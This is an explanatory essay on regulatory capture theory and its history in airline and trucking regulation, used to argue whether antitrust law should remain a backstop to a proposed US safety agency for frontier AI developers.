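# Regulatory capture and the case for keeping antitrust as a backstop to AI safety regulation

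## What is the dispute, and what do safety regulators and antitrust enforcers each do?

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator or a law comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, at the public's expense. Antitrust law prohibits monopolisation, anticompetitive mergers and agreements that restrain competition. Both come up in a dispute over how the United States should oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many people want Congress to create a specialist agency to keep such models from causing a catastrophe. Some of them also want antitrust law to give way, at least in part. Their opponents reply that the agency may come to serve the largest AI companies, so antitrust should stay in force as a backstop, a second legal check that still applies when the main regulator fails.

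In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for government power to block dangerous ones. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. In September Amodei also asked for permission under antitrust law for rival companies to agree on a slower pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, distrusted the combination of requests. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his view that companies making both want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Such barriers are costs or rules that newcomers must overcome and that protect incumbents,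 the companies already established in a market. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

An antitrust exemption is permission, by statute or from officials, for conduct that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the idea had already reached Congress. AI companies had also asked federal regulators for an exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (a moat is a barrier to entry).

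### How the tools differ

Economic regulation controls prices, entry and service in an industry. Safety regulation aims to prevent physical or other serious harm, whatever the price or number of suppliers. An AI safety agency would be a safety regulator, but the two kinds of regulation overlap, because officials who can refuse a model's release on safety grounds also decide, in effect, who gets to compete.

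A safety regulator does much of its work before anything goes wrong. It writes rules, its staff test products or inspect premises, and under an approval scheme a company may not sell a product until the regulator agrees. Antitrust works mostly through lawsuits filed after the conduct has occurred. Its statutes forbid broad classes of conduct, and according to the FTC's guide to them, courts decide which practices are illegal based on the facts of each case. An AI company needs no antitrust licence to train a model or sell access to it. Mergers are the main exception to enforcement after the fact, since companies planning large ones must notify the government in advance, and the FTC can ask a court to delay a deal while the agency examines its effects.

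The people involved also have different expertise. An AI safety agency would presumably hire staff able to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or take down a power grid. Antitrust cases go to general courts, where a judge may hear a dispute about AI one month and one about hospital mergers the next. Federal antitrust enforcers build up knowledge of particular industries, but mainly of how companies compete in them.

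The United States often applies both antitrust law and industry-specific regulation to the same industry. The Justice Department enforces antitrust law in telecommunications, banking, railways and airlines, which all have their own regulators. Some mergers also need approval from a regulator that applies a "public interest" standard. Keeping antitrust enforcement alongside an AI agency would therefore not be unusual.

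Some scholars who worry about concentration in AI think antitrust lawsuits come too late even to protect competition. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that rules set in advance would probably work better. This is an argument for economic regulation, separate from the case for a safety agency, though a single body could in principle regulate both competition and safety.

### The antitrust statutes and who can sue

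Drawing on a standard casebook, Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American antitrust law is based on three prohibitions: anticompetitive agreements, improper monopolies and anticompetitive mergers. The FTC Act overlaps with all three.

| Provision | What it forbids | Who can sue under it |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act (1890), section 1 | Agreements that unreasonably restrain trade | Justice Department, states, private parties |
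| Sherman Act, section 2 | Monopolisation, and attempts or conspiracies to monopolise | Justice Department, states, private parties |
| Clayton Act (1914), section 7 | Mergers and acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition or lead towards monopoly | Justice Department, FTC, states, private parties |
| FTC Act (1914), section 5 | Unfair methods of competition; unfair or deceptive practices | FTC only |

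Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so AI companies may violate it if they promise one another to hold back a model, but not if each decides to do so alone. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they will hear no justification. These usually include price fixing, dividing up markets, and agreements between competitors to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

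Under Section 2, a plaintiff must show that a company won or kept its monopoly by improper means. Being large, or even a monopolist, is not an offence, so a developer that dominates only because customers prefer its model does not violate the section. Any theory of antitrust as a backstop has to account for the fact that a market can be very concentrated without anyone having broken the law.

Criminal fines under the Sherman Act can reach $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, or more where the gains or losses were larger. Individuals also face up to ten years in prison. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it normally reserves prosecution for clear cases such as price fixing. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses and ask a court to stop the conduct. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents under federal law or use their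 states' own antitrust statutes.

Private parties bring most antitrust suits, and they have already filed one over AI development without needing any agency's approval. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege a pact to slow development, which they say harms paying subscribers.

States and private plaintiffs answer to neither the FTC nor the Justice Department, and that independence matters more than it did a year ago. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* describes the FTC as now no less beholden to the White House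 than the Justice Department.

### The consumer welfare standard

Since 1979 the Supreme Court has read the Sherman Act as a law to protect consumer welfare. Under the consumer welfare standard, courts judge a practice by its effect on consumers, not by whether it hurts a particular competitor. JD Supra's *Congress Hears Challenges To The Consumer Welfare Standard* (2019) cites a 1995 appeals court ruling that conduct is anticompetitive only if it harms allocative efficiency, by sending resources to less valuable uses, and also raises prices above competitive levels or lowers quality.

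Lawyers have disagreed for years about antitrust's consumer welfare standard. Lipsky (2017) defended it in Senate testimony because courts need a workable and predictable rule. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that five experts would often give six definitions of it, and in his *Remarks* he called it "a catch phrase, not a standard". Some critics prefer a test based on harm to the competitive process itself. Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026) compare the two in *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard* and find more overlap than either side usually admits. The dispute matters less for AI safety than one might expect, because neither test measures the chance that a model helps to kill people who never used it.

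### The argument for displacing antitrust

Suppose a company sells access to a model, and a customer uses it to disable a city's water supply. Economists call the harm to residents an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. Neither buyer nor seller has much reason to take such harm into account. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warns that without enforceable standards, some AI companies will cut corners for profit and leave everyone else to bear the harm.

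Competition does not obviously fix this problem and may make it worse. Each developer might prefer that all of them test carefully, but any developer that slows down alone loses customers. Felstead calls the result a race to the bottom on safety. Faster releases and lower prices, which count as benefits in an antitrust case, can then mean more risk for outsiders. In the suit over the alleged slowdown, the plaintiffs call the delay an injury, while people worried about catastrophe want that delay. Europe's top antitrust enforcer disagrees that competition adds to the danger, if the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* is a fair summary.

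Antitrust courts also have little room to weigh safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already chosen competition, and judges could not consider the argument that competition itself was too dangerous for one profession. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would rely on this, with triple damages and years of litigation at stake. One of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) went further and said that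 weighing competition against other benefits is beyond the enforcers' remit and expertise.

Together, these points make a respectable case for giving safety regulators responsibility for catastrophic AI risk. Almost nobody proposes that antitrust judges should decide which models are safe. But the case for displacing antitrust depends on a further premise, that antitrust would get in the agency's way. It might, if fear of lawsuits stopped developers from sharing safety findings or agreeing to pause. Felstead takes that fear seriously but still rejects a general exemption from antitrust law for AI companies. He notes that most of the conflict would disappear if a statute ordered developers to stop at a given danger threshold, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

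### The argument for a backstop

The opposing case runs through several steps, and evidence could break it at any of them.

1. An agency gains power over who may build or release frontier AI. The text of a bill settles this. A duty to publish safety reports gives officials little hold over entry, while a power to refuse release gives them a great deal.
2. Incumbents shape the agency. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. The record of past agencies can show how often he was right, and whether safety agencies are as vulnerable as those that set prices.
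3. The agency's rules exclude rivals or go soft. Exclusion is Stiglerian capture, in which industry obtains rules that limit entry or competition. Softness is corrosive capture, in which industry gets rules weakened, delayed or left unenforced. Compliance costs for small and large companies bear on exclusion; inspection and penalty records bear on softness.
4. If Congress or the courts have displaced antitrust, no other body can act. To check this, one has to look at who else is left: legislators, judges who review the agency's decisions, state governments, injured people suing for compensation.

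*Anthropic Armageddon*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, illustrates exclusion with a hypothetical in which the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics and make it so expensive that no generic ever reaches the market. In AI, according to the op-ed, stated safety concerns would be the means of exclusion. The analogy explains how such capture would work, but it is not evidence that anyone is doing it.

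The list rests on an unstated assumption that antitrust, if it survived, could do something useful. This is easier to believe when capture excludes rivals than when it weakens regulation. A court can break up an agreement between companies to shut out a rival, but the Sherman Act doesn't let it order a timid agency to inspect more strictly. Antitrust that protects against Stiglerian capture could therefore offer no protection against corrosive capture.

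The steps also don't need to be near-certain for the argument to have force. If, for illustration, each of the four steps has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Whether that justifies keeping antitrust depends on how much harm a captured agency could do, how much of that harm antitrust would prevent, and how much harm antitrust would do in the meantime by discouraging cooperation on safety.

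### Four positions

Two choices, whether to create an agency and whether to keep antitrust, give four combinations.

The backstop argument opposes relying on a safety agency without antitrust enforcement. Few people openly defend exempting the whole industry from antitrust law. Amodei's proposals go only partway, combining a strong government role in testing with an exemption for agreements about the pace of AI development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call even this limited request a ruse.

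One position is to create a safety agency and keep antitrust enforcement as well. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey held this view, wanting AI rules set in advance and no antitrust exemption. Nearly all the others also opposed a congressional exemption, although many would welcome guidance from the enforcers on what cooperation is lawful. However, the Chamber asked them about agreements to slow AI development, not about what should happen to antitrust once a safety agency exists.

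Relying on antitrust and liability, without a safety agency, would leave safety to private standards, competition and lawsuits by people whom AI has injured. Another of the Chamber's experts proposed something similar, suggesting that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing antitrust law. This approach avoids the risk that a new agency would be captured. However, nobody with legal authority would check a model before release, and compensation would be of little use after a large enough disaster.

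With neither a safety regulator nor antitrust enforcement, companies would police themselves and be protected from antitrust law while they did it. AI leaders agreed to police themselves in a White House accord signed in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), and Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, responded that Congress should legislate as it had for railways, medicines and nuclear power. Antitrust law still applies to the companies that signed, but a broad exemption passed before any safety agency exists would leave them subject to neither.

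## Why would a regulator come to serve the industry it regulates?

For much of the twentieth century, most economists saw regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who corrected market failures such as monopoly and pollution, as Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues recount in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022). But in the 1950s, according to Alan Altshuler, political scientists published studies arguing that companies had captured their regulators. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, later offered an economic explanation for this capture.

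Stigler had studied electricity prices with Claire Friedland and found no evidence that regulation lowered them for consumers. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he tried to explain why such regulation existed and lasted. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He knew that some rules plainly hurt an industry, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought they were exceptions.

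### What an industry can get from the state

A government can lawfully compel people, which no company can do. Stigler listed four ways in which an industry might profit from that power.

The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from the state is a subsidy. By 1968 American airlines had collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments, which they received even if they carried no mail. An industry can also ask the state to keep newcomers out. Stigler cited an estimate that the federal insurer of bank deposits had used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry into banking by 60%. An industry may also want the state to influence the sale of substitutes and complements. Butter producers, for example, would like it to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Finally, an industry may want officials to fix prices, because a cartel with many members struggles to stop them undercutting one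 another.

Control of entry is an especially attractive benefit for an industry to seek from government. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the oil industry just as much. Stigler argued that existing refiners preferred the quotas because a cash subsidy would attract new refiners, who would claim a share of it. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Andrew Ferguson's suspicion of AI companies that ask for regulation is an application of that hypothesis.

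Stigler thought the political process would keep an industry from getting everything a perfect cartel would give it. Official procedures are slow and costly. Outsiders also get a say, so small towns obtained television channels that the broadcasting industry would have put elsewhere to maximise its revenue. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily oil use, and the percentage fell as refineries got bigger. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese also notes that smaller businesses sometimes gain disproportionately from the political process. This doesn't fit well with the fear that the few largest AI companies would gain at the expense of all the others.

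### Why a few firms can outbid millions of consumers

Politicians need votes and resources, and an industry that wants regulation has to provide both. The resources can be campaign contributions, help with fundraising or jobs for party workers. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because a company can hire a congressman's law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a physician.

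Voters may put up with a rule that favors an industry because each of them loses too little to make fighting it worthwhile. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion a year from 100 million consumers to five firms. Each consumer loses $10 and each firm gains $200 million. Finding out about the rule would take more than $10 worth of most people's time, but a firm could spend $50 million defending it and get back four times that amount. Even if the rule cost consumers $1.5 billion and gave the firms only $1 billion, each consumer would lose $15 and have hardly more reason to act.

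Economists call the consumer's position rational ignorance, and elections do little to correct it. A traveller who prefers trains to planes can show it with every ticket, but a voter chooses a representative only every few years, on hundreds of issues at once. Stigler pointed out that nobody can win office by uniting everyone who mildly opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards. The industries that benefit care far more, and they will work to replace a representative who refuses them.

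Small groups are also easier to organise. People who benefit from a campaign do so even if they contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Five firms can see which of them is shirking, and with $200 million at stake, one firm might pay for the whole campaign itself. A hundred million consumers can't monitor each other, and none of them has enough at stake to fund a campaign alone. Stigler took this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson. Capture can happen this way without anyone being corrupt, and the politicians may not even know that the rule is harmful.

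### Stigler's evidence from trucks and barbers

Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law. By the early 1930s every state limited the dimensions and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. He used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to explain each state's weight limit with three factors. The first was the number of trucks per 1,000 people in farming, since farmers wanted to use heavy trucks. The second was the average length of a railway haul in the state, since trucks competed best over short distances and so threatened long-haul railways less. The third was the share of highways with a good surface.

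All three factors were statistically significant, and each worked in the direction he expected. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railway hauls were longer and where the roads were better. But a conscientious official who cared only about the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones, so that part of the result fits the public-interest view equally well. Texas and Louisiana provide stronger evidence. A truck does the same damage to a road however many railway stations it serves, but both states limited its load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more, and so competed with the railway, while allowing 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

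In this example the regulated industry, trucking, was the victim. The railways had used the state against a substitute for rail, which is one of Stigler's four benefits but not quite what people usually mean when they say an agency serves the industry it regulates.

His other test concerned occupational licensing, which makes it a crime to practise a trade without permission. For each occupation, Stigler tried to explain the year in which a state first regulated entry. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it made up more of the workforce, which gave it more votes, and if more of its members lived in large cities, which made it easier for them to organise. The results were weak. Nine coefficients were significant and had the sign he predicted, but more than half were not significant, and many of those had the wrong sign.

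When Stigler pooled the occupations, the effect of size was indistinguishable from zero (a t-statistic of 0.59, where about 2 is the usual threshold). Occupations with more of their members in large cities did get licensing laws sooner, by roughly 1.2 years for every ten percentage points (a t-statistic of 4.00). Stigler blamed crude data for some of the disappointing results. For example, he used the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states were already licensing them by 1910. He also compared occupations with one another and found that the licensed ones had higher incomes and that their members worked less often for businesses, which have a reason to resist licensing. He claimed only "a modicum" of support from that comparison.

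In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner called the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available, but found significant weaknesses in its reasoning and evidence. That still seems a fair assessment of the 1971 article, whose argument about stakes and organisation is much stronger than its statistics.

### A regulator who must please two groups

In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, generalized the theory. In his model, the regulator wants political support from both producers, who like profits, and consumers, who dislike high prices. The regulator therefore stops raising the price when a further increase would lose more support from consumers than it would gain from producers.

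A simplified version with fixed weights shows how this works. Let demand be q = 100 − p, where p is the price, and let each unit cost 20 to make. The industry's profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value the product above what they pay for it, is (100 − p)²/2. If the regulator puts a weight of 0.6 on profit and 0.4 on consumer surplus, political support is

S = 0.6(p − 20)(100 − p) + 0.4(100 − p)²/2.

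Support is greatest where a small change in price makes no difference to it:

0.6(120 − 2p) − 0.4(100 − p) = 0, or 32 − 0.8p = 0, which gives p = 40.

| Price | Quantity sold | Profit | Consumer surplus | Political support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (competition) | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 1,280 |
| 40 (regulator's choice) | 60 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,440 |
| 60 (monopoly) | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,280 |

With equal weights, the regulator would choose the competitive price of 20. Raising the weight on profit from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the price halfway to the monopoly level, so in this example a modest bias does considerable harm. Compared with competition, consumers lose 1,400 and the industry gains 1,200. The remaining 200 is the value lost from sales that no longer take place.

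The effect of a regulator's bias towards producers also depends on how competitive the industry was before regulation. The same regulator would raise the price in a competitive industry, which would welcome regulation, and lower it in a monopolised one, which would fight it. So a regulator can favour producers and still leave the public better off than no regulation would. Looking back in Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman writes that the idea of an agency serving only its industry soon gave way to one of bargaining among several interests. In his view, the prediction that lasted was that officials will always hear the industry but will notice any other group only after it organises.

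### Information, jobs and outlook

In Stigler's account, an industry comes close to buying regulation from politicians. Later work describes ways an industry can influence officials without buying anything.

One explanation starts from what the industry knows. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models, in the spirit of the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in which a legislature oversees an agency that regulates a firm. The firm knows its own costs, but the legislature does not and relies on the agency to find out. Suppose an electricity company says that each unit costs $30 to produce when the true figure is $20, and that it sells 10 million units a year at a price set to cover its costs. If the agency discovers the truth and reports it, the company loses $100 million a year. The company would therefore pay up to that amount, in money or favours, for the agency's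 silence. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it uncovers, or by choosing pricing rules that reduce what the company gains by hiding its costs.

Officials who take no favours from an industry may still depend on it for facts. Moss and Carpenter's *Conclusion* to their edited book on capture summarises an analysis by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. When a subject is complex enough, regulators have to get specialised information from business, and their decisions may lean towards business even though they are trying to serve the public. McCarty adds that the public may sometimes have no better option than this kind of regulation, if the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

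Regulators may also favor an industry because they hope to work in it later, a problem usually called the revolving door. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, compare it with bribery. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. An official who has seen lenient predecessors move into good jobs needs no agreement, so there is nothing for ordinary anti-corruption measures to detect. They also warn that closing the revolving door has costs, which is plausible because many of the people who understand an industry have worked in it. Complaints about the revolving door have long rested more on innuendo than on data, according to Chicago Booth, though researchers have begun to measure how many people move and how this affects regulators' decisions.

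Companies can also use threats. An official may want to act in the public interest but expect a lawsuit or a political attack for doing so. Dal Bó's review covers this kind of pressure as well as gentler methods.

Regulators who deal with an industry every day may take on its assumptions and vocabulary, until they sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps the public. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and it is the hardest form of influence to detect. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He expected that the older such a body grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars of capture have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss (2014)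 point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it shows only what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission went on to do.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Industries seldom campaign alone. The economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance in the early twentieth-century American South between Baptists, who campaigned openly for laws against selling liquor on Sundays, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally and quietly supported the same laws. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument to repeat in public, and the bootleggers gained a day each week without legal competition.

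The Baptists and the bootleggers did not need to deceive each other or even meet, but they did have to want the same rule. The details of a rule can show whose interests it suits. A ban on legal sales let the bootleggers keep their customers, whom they would have lost if the Baptists had persuaded people to stop drinking.

In Lancieri and colleagues, Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, suggests that Amazon may support a higher federal minimum wage because it would hurt smaller competitors more. The editors similarly describe Hewlett Packard pressing for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. Companies need not be unusually cynical to do this. Noll and Owen, in *What Makes Reform Happen*, observe that people with a financial stake in a regulatory decision typically present their position as a matter of equity or efficiency,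 because the process requires such arguments.

A rule can be good even if a bootlegger supports it. Cass Sunstein, who ran the same White House office from 2009 to 2012, accepts that companies sometimes seek regulation to stop competitors from underselling them. But he adds that such a rule may still improve welfare, and that only a study of its costs and benefits can show whether it does. The fact that a company would profit from an AI safety law is therefore a good reason to read the law closely, but not to reject it.

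### What the theory did not predict

Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had removed much of its economic regulation of airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications. If incumbents had acquired those rules and profited from them, it is hard to see why they lost them. Peltzman (1989) revisited the theory in light of such changes in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, agrees that a robust theory ought to explain them. He summar ​ises the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk as arguing that industries had captured the agencies, but members of Congress exposed the protectionism in public hearings and reformers took over the agencies from within.

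In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman sat on a government committee that was considering more competition in freight. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it. The railways and the businesses that shipped goods stood to gain, but did not actively lobby for it. Eventually Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most of the 435 members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and that the plan had to die, which it did. As president in 1975, Ford made the same reform a priority, and within five years the committee's whole agenda was law.

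Peltzman's explanation is that inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and the collapse of the railways was costing Congress billions of dollars. This is plausible, but he offered it after the event, and a theory that can explain both the survival and the repeal of the same rules does not predict which will happen. He concedes that there is still no good theory of when regulation begins or ends. He also writes that industries often oppose a new agency and then play a prominent part in running it. This narrower claim is enough to support the case for a backstop, because AI companies could resist the creation of a safety agency and still end up shaping it.

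The theory also fits badly with much of the health, safety and environmental regulation that spread in the 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes a later reassessment by Peltzman, who says the theory fits Stigler's own examples, trucking and licensing, but quickly ran into difficulties elsewhere. The blog's author finds it plausible that capture is a greater danger when government sets prices and conditions of entry.

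Sunstein is much harsher. In Lancieri and colleagues, he calls Stigler's general claim false, "even a kind of fairy tale". His counterexamples include a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, which carmakers strenuously opposed and officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. He says that he and other regulators issued such rules because they thought the benefits exceeded the costs. His evidence is good against a universal law of capture but weaker against cultural capture, since a regulator who had absorbed an industry's outlook would give the same sincere account. Sunstein himself allows for this possibility, which he calls "epistemic capture", where officials believe only part of the truth because of who informs them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter agrees that Stigler was largely wrong, but objects that Stigler had whole systems of regulation in mind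 and would not have been much troubled by a list of individual rules.

The historian William Novak disputes the story that Chicago economists discovered regulatory capture. He argues that Americans had worried about special interests since the start of their democracy, and that they created independent commissions partly to escape the corruption of legislatures. The commissions then attracted the same pressure. On this reading, as the business scholar Karthik Ramanna puts it, Chicago economists did less to discover capture than to popularise deregulation as the cure. If Novak is right, lobbyists would follow a power moved from one institution to another, whether it went to antitrust enforcers or a safety agency.

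*George Stigler's theory of economic regulation at 50*, which introduces a special issue of the journal *Public Choice*, still describes Stigler's as the dominant theory of regulation in economics.

### What would count as proof of capture

Stigler argued in 1975 that a policy's "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this reasoning, if large firms gain from a regulation, it was meant to benefit them. Carpenter and Moss regard this as a serious mistake. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is practically certain to find some.

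Carpenter has also shown mathematically how large, old firms can gain an advantage that nobody designed. A regulator that learns from experience has more data about established companies than about new ones, so it is less uncertain about their products and treats them more favourably, even if it cares only about risk.

A case from early radio shows how inferring regulatory capture can go wrong. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of frequencies for broadcasting. Scholars commonly attribute the refusal to the quiet influence of existing stations that wanted to limit competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found no evidence of improper influence by the broadcasters, according to Moss and Carpenter. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

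To prevent such errors, Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

1. What the public interest required, in terms specific enough that evidence or argument could prove them wrong.
2. That policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. That the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

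Neither motive nor benefit alone meets this standard. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left to join the cable company Comcast, little more than a year after casting pivotal votes in a series of decisions that favoured the industry. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible but unproven in that case. They say much the same of the old airline regulator, which probably comes closer than any other American agency to meeting their tests.

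They admit that such a demanding standard may miss real cases. It will tend to miss the subtler ones, because companies that rely on hints about future jobs, or on a shared outlook, leave little record of what they intended. A scholar can accept missing some cases to avoid false accusations, but Congress has to judge the risk of capture when it designs an agency, before there is any conduct to investigate.

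Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, an industry's influence reduces the value of regulation, but the public is still better off than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulation. Suppose a regulation brings benefits of $10 billion a year and costs $6 billion. If the industry's influence wastes $2.5 billion, the public still gains $1.5 billion, and capture is weak. If it wastes $5 billion, the public loses $1 billion, and capture is strong. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture quite rare. If they are right, the risk of capture is a reason to put checks on an agency but seldom justifies doing without one.

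They also distinguish corrosive capture from the kind Stigler described, which they call entry-barrier capture. They think corrosive capture is probably much more common now, and that a shared outlook is more likely to produce it. Nearly all firms can agree on wanting lower costs, whereas a barrier to entry helps some of them and hurts others.

Ramanna suggests that incumbents need the state to keep rivals out in industries where large firms have no natural cost advantage, but gain more from weaker rules where size already protects them. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, so by this logic the largest developers should mostly want less regulation, unless they fear cheaper rivals that can nearly match their models.

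There is little proof of either kind of capture. In 2006, Dal Bó described the empirical work on its causes and consequences as "scarce", and Moss and Carpenter later thought that still broadly correct, though becoming less so. Ramanna doubts that evidence will ever be plentiful. He argues that companies that are good at capture hide it, and that people with different political beliefs will never agree on what the public interest was. He compares capture to Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find. This goes too far, because some routes to capture leave traces that researchers can count, such as job moves. Still, the shortage of proof doesn't justify assuming that an agency will serve its industry, and it is only weak evidence that an agency won't.

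Moss and Carpenter are more hopeful because some agencies resist industry better than others, which means capture must be partly preventable. They list existing defences, including judicial review, press scrutiny and the duty to let the public comment on draft rules. They also discuss dividing responsibility for an industry among several regulators. Keeping antitrust enforcers at work beside an AI safety agency would divide responsibility in this way, although two federal bodies that answer to the same president are less independent of each other than they look.

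## What happened when agencies controlled entry to airlines and trucking?

Carpenter and Moss thought the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which regulated airlines, came closest to meeting their tests for capture. The CAB existed from 1938 to 1984 and for most of that time decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) held similar power over trucking companies from 1935. Neither industry was a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Starting an airline or a trucking company was otherwise fairly easy, so if hardly any new firms entered, the most likely reason was the agency.

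### How the board kept airlines out

Congress set up airline regulation during the Great Depression, when executives and officials feared "destructive competition", in which airlines would cut fares until none could afford to maintain its planes. The sixteen large existing airlines, known as trunk carriers, kept their routes automatically. To fly a route that another already served, a trunk carrier had to show that it would not harm the incumbent. According to Borenstein and Rose's *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (2014), the board in effect ruled out any new trunk carrier after 1938, although traffic grew by about 15% a year over the next four decades. It admitted some smaller airlines to serve small towns, but mostly kept them off the trunk carriers' routes. In 1958 a single airline had at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines shared at least 90%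 on another 57.

The board could keep an applicant out without rejecting it or explaining what was wrong with it. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, asked to carry passengers across the country for $79. The board gave the application low priority because other airlines already flew the route, and under its rules any application not heard within three years lapsed. World's application lapsed this way, according to Levine in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*. Levine was a lawyer at the board around that time, and he and an airline economist had calculated that World would earn 30 to 40% on its investment. When he wrote in 1976, World had applied again, at $89, and the ordinary fare was $174. By then the board had refused for almost six years to hear any request for a change in route rights, according to Kahn in *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?*.

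The board also controlled fares, and airlines on the same route usually charged the same. It approved general increases that the airlines proposed but was suspicious of discounts. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, investigated the board for a Senate subcommittee and recalled in PBS's *Up for Debate* that its enforcement staff spent about 95% of their time stopping prices that were too low. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became the board's chairman in 1977, remembered United Airlines wanting to refund skiers if there was no snow. The board's lawyers told him he couldn't permit it because the refund departed from the official fare.

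### Cheaper flights in California and Texas

The board did not control flights within a single state. In 1965 Levine compared fares inside California with the board's fares on the East Coast, and in 1976 he published newer figures that included Texas.

| Year | Route | Fare outside the board's control | Fare under the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Los Angeles–San Francisco, compared with Boston–Washington | $11.43 | $24.65 |
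| 1976 | Los Angeles–San Francisco | $22.50 | $44 |
| 1976 | Dallas–San Antonio | $25, or $15 on nights and weekends | $37 |

The 1965 comparison is between two different routes, but Boston and Washington are only 59 miles farther apart than Los Angeles and San Francisco, and the airlines used the same kind of turboprop plane. The journeys in the 1976 comparisons are identical.

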